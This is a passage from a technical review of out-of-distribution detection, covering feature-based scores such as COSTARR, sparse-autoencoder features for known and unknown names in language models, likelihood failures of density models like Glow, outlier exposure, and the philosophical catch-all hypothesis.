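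This method detects more than missing familiar features, because adding something to an image can raise the score even if every familiar feature is still there. But it measures what is left over after the network has accounted for the familiar parts, and it can't distinguish a hoverboard from an unimportant patch of background. What is left over also depends on what the explanation is compared with. For defects, Sivaprasad and Fritz compared the explanation with the image itself. For new classes that resemble old ones, they compared it with the features in one of the last layers, where a difference that earlier layers had already discarded can't affect the score.

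### Recovering features that the logit ignores

Small weights in the final layer help a classifier by reducing the influence of features that don't matter for a class, but they also hide unusual activity in those features. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) call this the attenuation hypothesis, and argue that a detector should use each feature both before and after the classifier multiplies it by its weight.

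Suppose the average dog has features (8, 1), and the dog class has weights (1, 0). A new object has features (8, 9). Both have a dog logit of 8, so the maximum logit doesn't distinguish them. COSTARR appends the weighted features (each feature times its dog weight) to the original features. The average dog becomes (8, 1, 8, 0) and the new object becomes (8, 9, 8, 0). The cosine similarity between these lists is 0.83, while a dog with exactly average features would score 1. COSTARR rescales this similarity to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the rescaled maximum logit.

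The same effect appears in real data for one ImageNet class. The average logit was 8.96 for images of the class and 8.14 for unknown images that the network had confidently assigned to it. The average COSTARR scores of the two groups were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested how well the method both classifies known images and rejects unknown ones. They measured the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly, averaged over different rates of wrongly accepting unknown images. The table shows results on NINCO, a dataset designed to contain no ImageNet classes, for a ResNet-50 and Hiera-H, a large vision transformer.

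| Score | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.664 | 0.760 |
| Weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Original features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.812 |

COSTARR did best on both networks, but the original features alone did almost as well. Most of its advantage over the maximum logit therefore seems to come from comparing an image's features with the average for its predicted class. This makes it similar to the feature distances in the previous section, and it still relies on categories for its averages.

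COSTARR can respond to unexpected activity as well as missing activity, so it also goes beyond the strict familiarity hypothesis. But the unexpected activity must occur in features that the network learned from known classes. If the hoverboard activates none of those features, COSTARR has no more information about it than the maximum logit provides.

### Known and unknown names in language models

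Some of a language model's internal features distinguish names it can recall facts about from names it can't. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at every layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A single number in this list rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to break the activation into features that are easier to interpret.

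A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation x from a dictionary of learned features:

x ≈ Dz.

Each column of D is one dictionary feature, and z lists how strongly each feature is active. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close to the original as possible while keeping most of z at zero. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature to work out what it responds to.

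In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method to find features that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Some features are active for names the model can recall facts about, and others for names it can't.

The researchers then changed the strength of these features while a chat model was answering questions. Strengthening the features for unknown names could make the model refuse questions about known people, and strengthening those for known names could make it invent facts about unknown people. The features for unknown names also seemed to disrupt the process that normally carries facts about a person to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer.

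Ferrando and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the base model, which had no chat training. The features still affected the chat model's refusals, which suggests that chat training used a mechanism that already existed in the base model.

A feature that becomes active for unknown names can still fit the familiarity hypothesis, because a network can build it out of missing familiarity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described such a circuit in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for known names suppress them.

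In simplified form, the strength of the refusal feature is

r = max(0, b − k),

where b is a constant and k is the strength of the features for known names. If b is 5, a famous name with k = 8 gives r = 0, and the model answers. An unknown name with k = 1 gives r = 4, and the model declines. This is an absence feature like those in Dietterich and Guyer's image classifier. It responds to unknown names in general, so the model doesn't need to have learned anything about a particular one.

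Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit with the basketball player Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin. The model normally named basketball as Jordan's sport and declined to name one for Batkin. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model named chess as Batkin's sport. Suppressing the features for unknown names had a similar effect.

The circuit can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. As with the hoverboard beside the dog, the familiar part of the input hides the part the model can't handle.

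These experiments are better causal evidence than the image studies because the researchers changed the features and observed the effects. But they concern a limited kind of novelty. The model had a category for Michael Batkin, since it identified the words as a person's name, but it had no information about that person. A name could also occur so rarely in the training data that the model recalls nothing about it. The features would then mark the name as unknown even though it isn't out-of-distribution.

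### What a dictionary of features leaves out

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly. The full equation is

x = Dz + ε,

where ε is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture. The reconstruction error is its squared length, ‖ε‖². Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 2), and the dictionary has features for the first two directions but none for the third. The best it can do is (3, 4, 0), which leaves ε = (0, 0, 2) and an error of 4. If a new kind of input tends to use the third direction, its reconstruction error will be unusually high.

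The idea of detecting novelty through poor reconstruction is much older than sparse autoencoders. Dietterich describes a self-driving van from the early 1990s whose network predicted both the steering angle and the camera image it had just received. If the predicted image was poor, the steering angle was probably unreliable too. He adds that very few people have made this work with deep networks. A powerful autoencoder can learn to compress images in general, and then it reconstructs unfamiliar ones well too.

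A sparse autoencoder could fail in the same way if some combination of its existing features happens to fit a new activation. It also can't detect a difference that leaves the activation unchanged.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used reconstruction error as part of a novelty score. They trained a small language model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so that any typo would be new to it. They added typos to some or all of the words and measured how the sparse autoencoder responded. When every word contained a typo, the text activated nearly 30% more dictionary features than the original.

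Their score combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how surprising the active features are:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is how often feature i is active there. A feature active on 1% of the training data gets a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, while one active on half of it gets a weight of zero. The table shows the AUROC for telling clean text from text with typos.

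| Score | 20% of words with typos | 80% of words with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error and surprising features | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The combined score did best at both levels, but its AUROC doesn't show how much the reconstruction error contributed. The published formula suggests the error may have contributed very little. It divides the error by the median, which makes that term about 1 for a typical training activation, whereas the average combined score on the training text was 528. Unless the researchers scaled the error differently, nearly all of the score came from the surprising features.

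The test also involves covariate shift, because a misspelled word is still the same word. Suresh and colleagues found higher average scores for Shakespeare (600) and modern poetry (558), but those texts differ from the stories in many ways. The same approach separated typos less clearly in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model that had probably seen many typos in training. None of these tests shows whether reconstruction error would flag a new category.

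The increase in active features seems to contradict Dietterich and Guyer, who found that new objects activate fewer, but the two studies counted different things. Dietterich and Guyer counted features of an image classifier above a chosen value, and the difference disappeared for very weak activity. Suresh and colleagues counted every dictionary feature that was active at all, anywhere in a text. An unfamiliar input could easily activate fewer features strongly and more features weakly. Even so, the increase suggests that novelty can show up as unusual activity as well as missing activity, if the dictionary already contains the features involved.

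Karmacharya and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to detect new image classes without using the reconstruction error. They compared an image's active dictionary features with the average for its predicted class, at several layers of the network. Their autoencoders keep the same number of features active for every image, so a new object can differ only in which features it activates. An AI model judged whether the most active features described what was in each image, and they matched familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones.

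With a vision transformer, this method had the best average AUROC, 0.924 compared with 0.894 for the Mahalanobis distance. Much of the improvement came from images that look very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits and clothing. On SSB-Hard, whose new classes closely resemble the training classes, it only tied with a refined Mahalanobis score at 0.726. With a ResNet-50, it scored 0.643 on the same images, well below the maximum logit's 0.725.

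## Density models that rate house numbers as likelier than their training photographs

A density model can learn without class labels how probable different inputs are. This makes it a good test of the strong claim that recognising novelty requires prior categories.

Density is probability per unit of volume, much as population density is people per square kilometre. A model assigns a density to each input, which researchers usually call the input's likelihood. The obvious detector, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, flags any input with a low likelihood.

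### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this detector can fail badly. They trained Glow, a density model, on CIFAR-10, and it assigned higher likelihoods to images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to its own training photographs.

Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z that should look like random noise. Its likelihood has two parts:

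log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first part measures how ordinary the noise is, and the second measures how much the network stretches space around the image. The table gives results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so lower figures mean higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Test images from the same source | Unfamiliar images |
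|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house number therefore had about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole spread of likelihood scores for house numbers sat higher, so the gap did not come from a few odd images. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, so the effect doesn't occur in reverse.

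Two other kinds of density model made the same error: PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image and rebuilds it. Averaging five Glow models hardly changed the result. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers scored higher than the training photographs throughout training.

The stretching term does not fully explain why house numbers get higher likelihoods than photographs. The noise term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, and the stretching term outweighed it. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally for every image, house numbers still got higher likelihoods.

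### High density with little probability

The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, so a very dense region can still be improbable if it is small enough. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, where it is about e^500 times higher than at a typical sample. But there is so little volume near the origin that samples practically never land there. They lie about √1,000, or 31.6, from the origin, and almost all are between 29 and 34 away.

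Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers are like the origin of a high-dimensional standard Gaussian, where density is highest but samples almost never fall. A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns house numbers high likelihood but never generates images that look like them. Similarly, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tested on the Fashion-MNIST model, yet the model never generates one.

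Density can mislead in three dimensions too. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) describe a picture in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and the rest are nearly black. The near-black colours vary by 10 units in each of red, green and blue, filling a volume of 1,000, while the whites vary by only 1 unit, filling a volume of 1. Both groups therefore have a density of about 0.001, so a detector that knows the exact density can't tell them apart, although most people would call the white pixels the odd ones.

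### Why simple images score well

Nalisnick and colleagues' models gave the highest likelihood to images of a single uniform colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10. In a smooth image, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) showed that flows learn such local correlations between pixels, which are not specific to the training images. A model that learns from photographs that neighbouring pixels usually match can presumably predict the plain background of a house number even more easily.

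Nalisnick and colleagues also gave a rough mathematical explanation for the version of Glow that stretches all inputs equally. If two collections have the same average image, the model gives a higher average likelihood to the one that varies less around it. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar averages, but house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. Making images greyer, which reduces their variation, raised their likelihood as predicted.

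A more general formula comes from Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem (2022), and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on it. The average log-likelihood of familiar data minus that of novel data equals

[H(novel) − H(familiar)] + [KL(novel) − KL(familiar)].

H is entropy, which measures how varied a collection of data is, and KL measures how poorly the model describes that collection. Novel data should have a high KL, which helps detection. But if the novel data is much simpler than the familiar data, its entropy is lower, and this difference can outweigh the difference in KL.

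This seems to be what happened with the house numbers. A Glow model trained on house numbers encodes them at 2.057 bits per dimension, while the one trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389, about 0.33 more, because they are unfamiliar. That unfamiliarity lowered their likelihood, but they are simple enough that the CIFAR-10 model still rated them likelier than its training photographs.

### The same data in other coordinates

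Density also depends on how engineers record the data. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 with a density of 2x. An input of 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and an input of 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so a detector ranks 0.1 as stranger. Now suppose the engineers record z = x⁴ instead. This loses no information, because anyone can recover x from z. The new density is the old one divided by the amount of stretching:

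p(z) = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²).

The input that was 0.9 now has a density of 0.6, and the one that was 0.1 has a density of 50, so the ranking has reversed. If the engineers record z = x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere and the detector can't rank the inputs.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that if the density is positive everywhere, some invertible change of coordinates will give the inputs almost any chosen set of densities. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They argue that whether an input is an anomaly shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since the object in the photograph is the same either way.

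The images a density model rates as unusual depend on the coordinates used for pixel values as well as on the training data. Cameras and image software transform those values for reasons unrelated to detection, and engineers rarely ask whether the result suits density scoring. The dependence on coordinates supports the weak claim that recognising novelty requires some prior standard of comparison.

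Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that an image the familiar source could never produce is an exception, because its true density is zero in every coordinate system. They think CIFAR-10's source could never produce house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh reply that any Gaussian noise in the photographs, however slight, would make every image possible, and that real density models spread some probability over all images anyway.

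A similar problem arises when a model divides the data too finely. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the images are dogs, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and each cat breed 5%. A model of breeds would then rate every dog as 100 times less likely than any cat, which doesn't help to detect images of anything else, such as aeroplanes. A model that only distinguished dogs from cats would avoid this.

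This is probably the best argument from density models for the strong claim, because choosing between breeds and species means choosing categories. But Li and colleagues argue more generally that the model should ignore irrelevant detail, which it could do by using outlines or textures instead of kinds of animal.

### When a worse model detects better

Even an exact density is not always the best detector. Li and colleagues consider familiar data from N(0,1), a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1, and novel data from N(2,1), the same curve centred on 2.

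The exact density depends only on an input's distance from 0. A detector using it ranks a novel input Y as stranger than a familiar input X when |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is normal with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so each is positive with a probability of 0.921. The AUROC is therefore

0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855.

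A badly wrong model that places the familiar data around −100 ranks inputs almost entirely by how far right they are, so it succeeds whenever Y > X. Its AUROC is about 0.921, higher than that of the exact density, because novel inputs lie to the right and the exact density gives −1.5 and 1.5 the same score.

The wrong model does better only because of where the novel data lies. If the novel data came from N(−2,1), the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.079, while the exact density's would still be 0.855. An engineer who doesn't know which side the novel data will fall on should prefer the exact density. The example shows the value of knowing something about the novel data more than it shows a defect in accurate models.

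In real models, too, a better fit does not guarantee better detection. Li and colleagues modelled ResNet-50 features with a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, and a cruder covariance matrix improved detection. They also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but AUROC eventually fell as the fit improved.

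A diffusion transformer, a more modern type of image generator, did no better in one of two tests. It learns to remove noise from images, and Li and colleagues used its error as the novelty score. When trained on ImageNet, it detected photographs of species from iNaturalist fairly well but failed badly on the Textures dataset. It could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately without having trained on them.

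Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true source of familiar images, so they knew the exact density of those images. They then trained a second Glow model on 40,000 images generated by the first. The second model fitted the familiar images less well than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected CelebA faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

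### Comparing with a background

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is novel depend on a ratio:

odds of novel = [p_novel(x) / p_familiar(x)] × prior odds.

The ratio of an input's density under novel data to its density under the training data does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels out. A likelihood detector uses only the denominator. To use the whole ratio, engineers have to guess what novel data looks like and fit a second, "background" model to it.

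Researchers have tried several backgrounds. Jie Ren and colleagues (2019) trained the background model on randomly altered copies of the training images, Joan Serrà and colleagues (2020) used a general image compressor, and Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) used a density model trained on a broad collection of images. The compressor makes the method a correction for complexity:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

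where L(x) is the size of the compressed image in bits. The CIFAR-10 Glow model needs about 10,600 bits for a typical photograph and 7,300 for a typical house number. If a compressor needed 14,000 and 8,500 bits (invented figures), the scores would be −3,400 and −1,200. The house number would now have the higher score and look stranger, as it should.

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several fixes using a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST's clothing images. The table gives the AUROC on five of the paper's eight sets of unfamiliar images.

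| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| Photographs of scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

The complexity correction fixed the problem with digits but did no better than guessing on scenes and noise. Noise is hard to compress, so subtracting its compressed size makes it look familiar. In ranking terms, the likelihood ratio missed about half of what plain likelihood had caught among the house numbers. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, also found that methods trained on altered copies of the familiar images fail on some datasets.

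One repair in the comparison, likelihood regret, avoided this trade-off. It measures how much an image's likelihood rises when engineers readjust part of the VAE to suit that image. Its better version had an AUROC of at least 0.961 on all eight sets. The result is encouraging but comes from one type of model and one collection of small, simple images.

The results for plain likelihood count against the strong claim. The VAE had no class labels, yet it separated clothing from scenes almost perfectly. Its errors seem to depend on how simple the images are, so it probably wasn't relying on hidden groups such as shirts and shoes. But scenes differ from clothing in much more than their class, so the result doesn't show that a density model can detect a new class that closely resembles the old ones.

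### Typicality and local dimension

A typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. In the form that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed, it accepts a single input if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data and ε is the threshold. A house number at 2.389 bits per dimension is then suspicious because it is so far below the familiar average.

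The test succeeded in several cases where plain likelihood had failed, though its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of density model. It also accepts any novel image with an ordinary likelihood, so adding noise to a house number until it needed 3.4 bits per dimension would probably make the test accept it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin with a 75% chance of heads is tossed 100 times, the likeliest single sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads, so a typicality test flags all heads. They point out that replacing one typical sequence with all heads would give a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. Someone who saw 100 heads would still be suspicious, but perhaps because they would think of a two-headed coin. A likelihood ratio makes this comparison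 with another explanation explicit.

Li and colleagues add that whether an input looks typical depends on what the detector measures. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the origin's distance from the centre is very unusual, but the average of its coordinates is 0, which is ordinary.

A related method, density of states estimation, checks whether several statistics of an input have values that are common in familiar data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes it in a benchmark for brain recordings, using the total likelihood and the two terms that make it up, a noise term and a stretching term. Checking the terms separately can catch an image whose total is ordinary only because two unusual terms cancel out.

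In 2024, Hamidreza Kamkari and colleagues proposed a detector that uses local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary while remaining plausible under the model. A plain image might vary in only a few ways, such as overall brightness, while a detailed photograph can vary in many. If an image has a high likelihood but a low local dimension, it probably lies in a dense region with very little volume. The detector therefore accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high.

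This approach directly addresses the difference between density and probability, and it doesn't require a background model. But a novel image as complex as the training photographs could have ordinary values on both measures. The detector also still uses likelihood, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

### A limit on every detector

Zhang and colleagues proved that no detector can beat random guessing on every possible kind of novel data. A detector reduces each input to a score, and different inputs can have the same score. A novel distribution can therefore differ from the familiar one but produce exactly the same distribution of scores, which gives the detector an AUROC of 0.5 on that data.

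For example, suppose the familiar data is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, which looks like a round cloud of points. If we move every point onto a diagonal line through the centre without changing its distance from the centre, the cloud becomes a line, but each point keeps the same density under the original Gaussian. A likelihood detector can't distinguish the line from the cloud, even if its density model is exact, and neither can a typicality test based on likelihood.

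Here the score, rather than the features, fails to represent the difference. A different score, such as distance from the diagonal, could detect it but would miss something else. The theorem means that any guarantee needs an assumption about what the novel data is like, and later theorems on learnability address which assumptions are enough. It doesn't show that detectors must fail on realistic images, since the novel data that defeats a particular detector may be contrived.

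Zhang and colleagues attribute the house-number result to errors in the models, not to the use of likelihood. Suppose a source produces one million familiar images with equal probability and never produces 10,000 novel ones. A model that wrongly spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the novel images gives each of them a probability of 0.000001 and each familiar image 0.00000099. Every novel image is then likelier than every familiar one. But the model generates a novel image only 1% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on familiar images is −13.826, compared with −13.816 for a model without the error, so training does little to correct it.

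Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN-type model to give low likelihood to particular unfamiliar images and found that it could still fit the familiar ones well. Such models can therefore avoid the error, at least when engineers supply the unfamiliar images in advance. The result doesn't show whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would reject house numbers, because nobody knows the true density of photographs. Zhang and colleagues accept that their assumption about house numbers can't be tested.

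### Recent attempts to rescue density models

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the best possible detector if novel inputs are spread uniformly. In that case the background density is constant, so the likelihood ratio ranks inputs in the same order as likelihood. But the assumption depends on the choice of coordinates, because data that is uniform in one coordinate system is usually not uniform in another. Järve and colleagues also trained a density model on ResNet-18 features instead of pixels, to test whether pixels were the problem. Using features could reduce the influence of irrelevant detail, but if the features come from a classifier, they already depend on the categories it was trained to distinguish.

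*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* uses the entropy formula to show that increasing the entropy of unfamiliar inputs improves detection by likelihood, and confirms this on ten pairs of datasets. Such a detector needs another way to tell which inputs are unfamiliar, because raising the entropy of all inputs equally would not change the difference between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

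Another approach examines the noise that a flow produces from an image. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, found that unfamiliar images turn into noise that is highly unusual in ways the likelihood doesn't capture. For example, a vector of 3,072 ones has exactly the length expected of 3,072 random draws from a standard Gaussian, so its density is ordinary. But random draws would vary, so a test of whether the values follow a bell curve would reject the vector.

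Bomatter and colleagues report that their test doesn't favour simple images and needs no unfamiliar data. It also strictly controls the rate of false alarms on familiar images. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that it must miss some kinds of novel data, such as images that the flow turns into ordinary noise.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that most repairs reduce a density model to one or a few numbers. Its method uses a probabilistic circuit, which builds a complex distribution out of simple ones, and keeps the likelihood computed at each node. It also judges whole batches of inputs, which can reveal differences that no single input does. For example, one point on the diagonal of a round cloud is unremarkable, but a hundred points in a row along it would be very suspicious. However, a self-driving car may have to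 react to the first unfamiliar object it meets, before it can collect a batch.

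## Giving the model a class for everything else

Zhang and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee detection without assuming something about what novel inputs look like. Engineers can supply that assumption with examples. They collect photographs of things other than cats and dogs, label them all "other", and train the classifier on three classes instead of two. The classifier can then label an aeroplane "other" instead of having to choose between cat and dog. Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to repair a classifier that has no output for "neither".

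But the extra class only covers what its examples teach. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would bring the probability of "other" to

p(other) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)),

where p(x) is the density of the cat and dog photographs, q(x) is the density of the photographs labelled "other", and π is the share of training photographs with that label. This is a likelihood ratio, with the "other" photographs as the background. If neither collection contains anything like a jellyfish, both densities are close to zero there, and training does almost nothing to settle how the network will classify one.

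### Keyboards, porcupines and everything else

Li and colleagues tested the extra class on a small scale. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". When they showed it the remaining classes, the network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice.

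Bottles and cans look like cups, while hamsters and mice look more like porcupines than like anything in the "other" class. The network had presumably learned to classify furry animals as porcupines, since the training images showed no other furry animal.

Li and colleagues measured how similar the classes were by comparing their names using BERT, a language model. Names are only a rough guide to how things look. For example, the "mouse" class in CIFAR-100 contains the animal, but next to "keyboard" the word could just as well mean the computer accessory.

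Cups and skyscrapers also cover very little of what falls outside the learned categories. Li and colleagues conclude that the examples must represent the unfamiliar inputs the model will later receive. They consider this unrealistic for tasks like driving, where the unfamiliar object is different each time. A larger and more varied set of examples might still work better.

### Training a classifier to be unsure

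Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used much more varied examples and mostly did without the extra class. Their method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes whenever it sees an outlier. The loss is

L = E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ log f_k(x′)].

Here f_k is the probability the classifier gives to class k, and K is the number of classes. E_in is an average over familiar images x with their labels y, E_out is an average over outliers x′, and λ sets how much the outliers count. The first term is the usual penalty for misclassifying familiar images.

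The second term is smallest when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes, an outlier adds a penalty of 4.15 if the network assigns 91% to truck and 1% to each other class, but only 2.30 if it assigns 10% to every class. After this training, the detector can use the maximum softmax probability as before.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for classifiers of house numbers and CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, after removing every picture that also appears in CIFAR. For larger photographs, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, without the 1,000 classes normally used. For text, they used sentences from Wikipedia. They tested the detectors on other datasets, and the table gives the average AUROC.

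| Familiar data | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Photographs of scenes | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

These are large improvements, and some extended to inputs quite unlike the outliers used in training. The house-number classifier's training outliers were all natural photographs, yet its AUROC on a set of icons, including emojis, rose from 0.964 to 0.998.

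The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Cutting the web pictures to 50,000 barely changed the results, but a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from CIFAR-10's ten classes. Artificial outliers also worked poorly. When the outliers were familiar images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generator raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, while adding real outliers raised it to 0.972.

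On some test sets, the classifier may have recognised kinds of image it had already seen among its training outliers. The outliers and the test images came from separate datasets, but 80 Million Tiny Images was collected by searching the web for tens of thousands of nouns, so it probably contains many of the same kinds of thing as the test sets. The icons are better evidence that the classifier learned something more general.

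Hendrycks and colleagues also applied the method to a PixelCNN-type density model, training it to give outliers a lower likelihood than familiar photographs. The model's AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 rose from 0.158 to 0.758, but a threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers would still flag 87% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Outlier exposure improved detection with an extra class, but this approach remained less competitive than training the classifier to spread its probability over the known classes when given an outlier. The familiarity hypothesis suggests a possible reason. A classifier trained to give outliers low confidence may only need to require more familiar features before it makes a confident prediction. With an extra class, it has to learn what everything else looks like, which is much harder to learn from examples.

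### The cost on blurred and unusual photographs

Outlier exposure can make a classifier worse at recognising known objects in unusual conditions. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure and another without it. They tested both on photographs of the same classes from two other collections, and on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and snow. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on these photographs, and also lowered it on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. It improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits.

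The loss function suggests why this happens. With unlimited data, the probability that the classifier gives to class y would be

f_y(x) = [p(x) p(y | x) + λ q(x) / K] / [p(x) + λ q(x)].

Suppose that λq(x) is 20 times p(x) for a foggy photograph of a dog, because hazy pictures are much more common among the outliers than among the familiar photographs. With ten classes, the perfect classifier gives "dog" a probability of 14% and each other class 9.5%. It still predicts "dog", but the margin is so small that a real classifier with small errors could easily predict another class.

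Hendrycks and colleagues had set λ so that outlier exposure barely affected accuracy on familiar data, and they used it only for ten passes through the data at the end of training. Li and colleagues used it throughout training, with twice as many outliers as familiar images in each batch, which may explain some of the difference. A self-driving car needs to recognise a pedestrian in fog as well as notice a strange object, so the accuracy loss would matter even if detection improved.

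### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories that nobody has thought of yet. A scientist who uses Bayes' rule has to divide 100% of her belief among the hypotheses on her list, even though the true one may be missing. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true.

The statistician G. A. Barnard described the underlying difficulty in a discussion first published in 1962 and republished as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and Barnard thought that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain the data.

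The catch-all completes the list, but it doesn't make definite predictions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hypotheses are diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms, and the catch-all is that some unknown disease caused them. Measles makes a rash likely, but "some unknown disease" doesn't make any particular symptom likely or unlikely, so we're missing one of the numbers required to apply Bayes' rule.

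That missing number can decide the answer. Suppose a classifier starts with a 5% probability that an input is something other than a cat or a dog, and that the known classes together give this input a probability of 0.001. If "other" gives it a probability of q, then

P(other | x) = 0.05q / (0.05q + 0.95 × 0.001).

The probability of "other" stays at 5% if q is 0.001, rises to 84% if q is 0.1, and falls to 0.05% if q is 0.00001. Defining the class as "something else" gives no reason to prefer any of these values. "Other" becomes more likely than the known classes only when q exceeds 0.019, and information about cats and dogs can't show whether it does.

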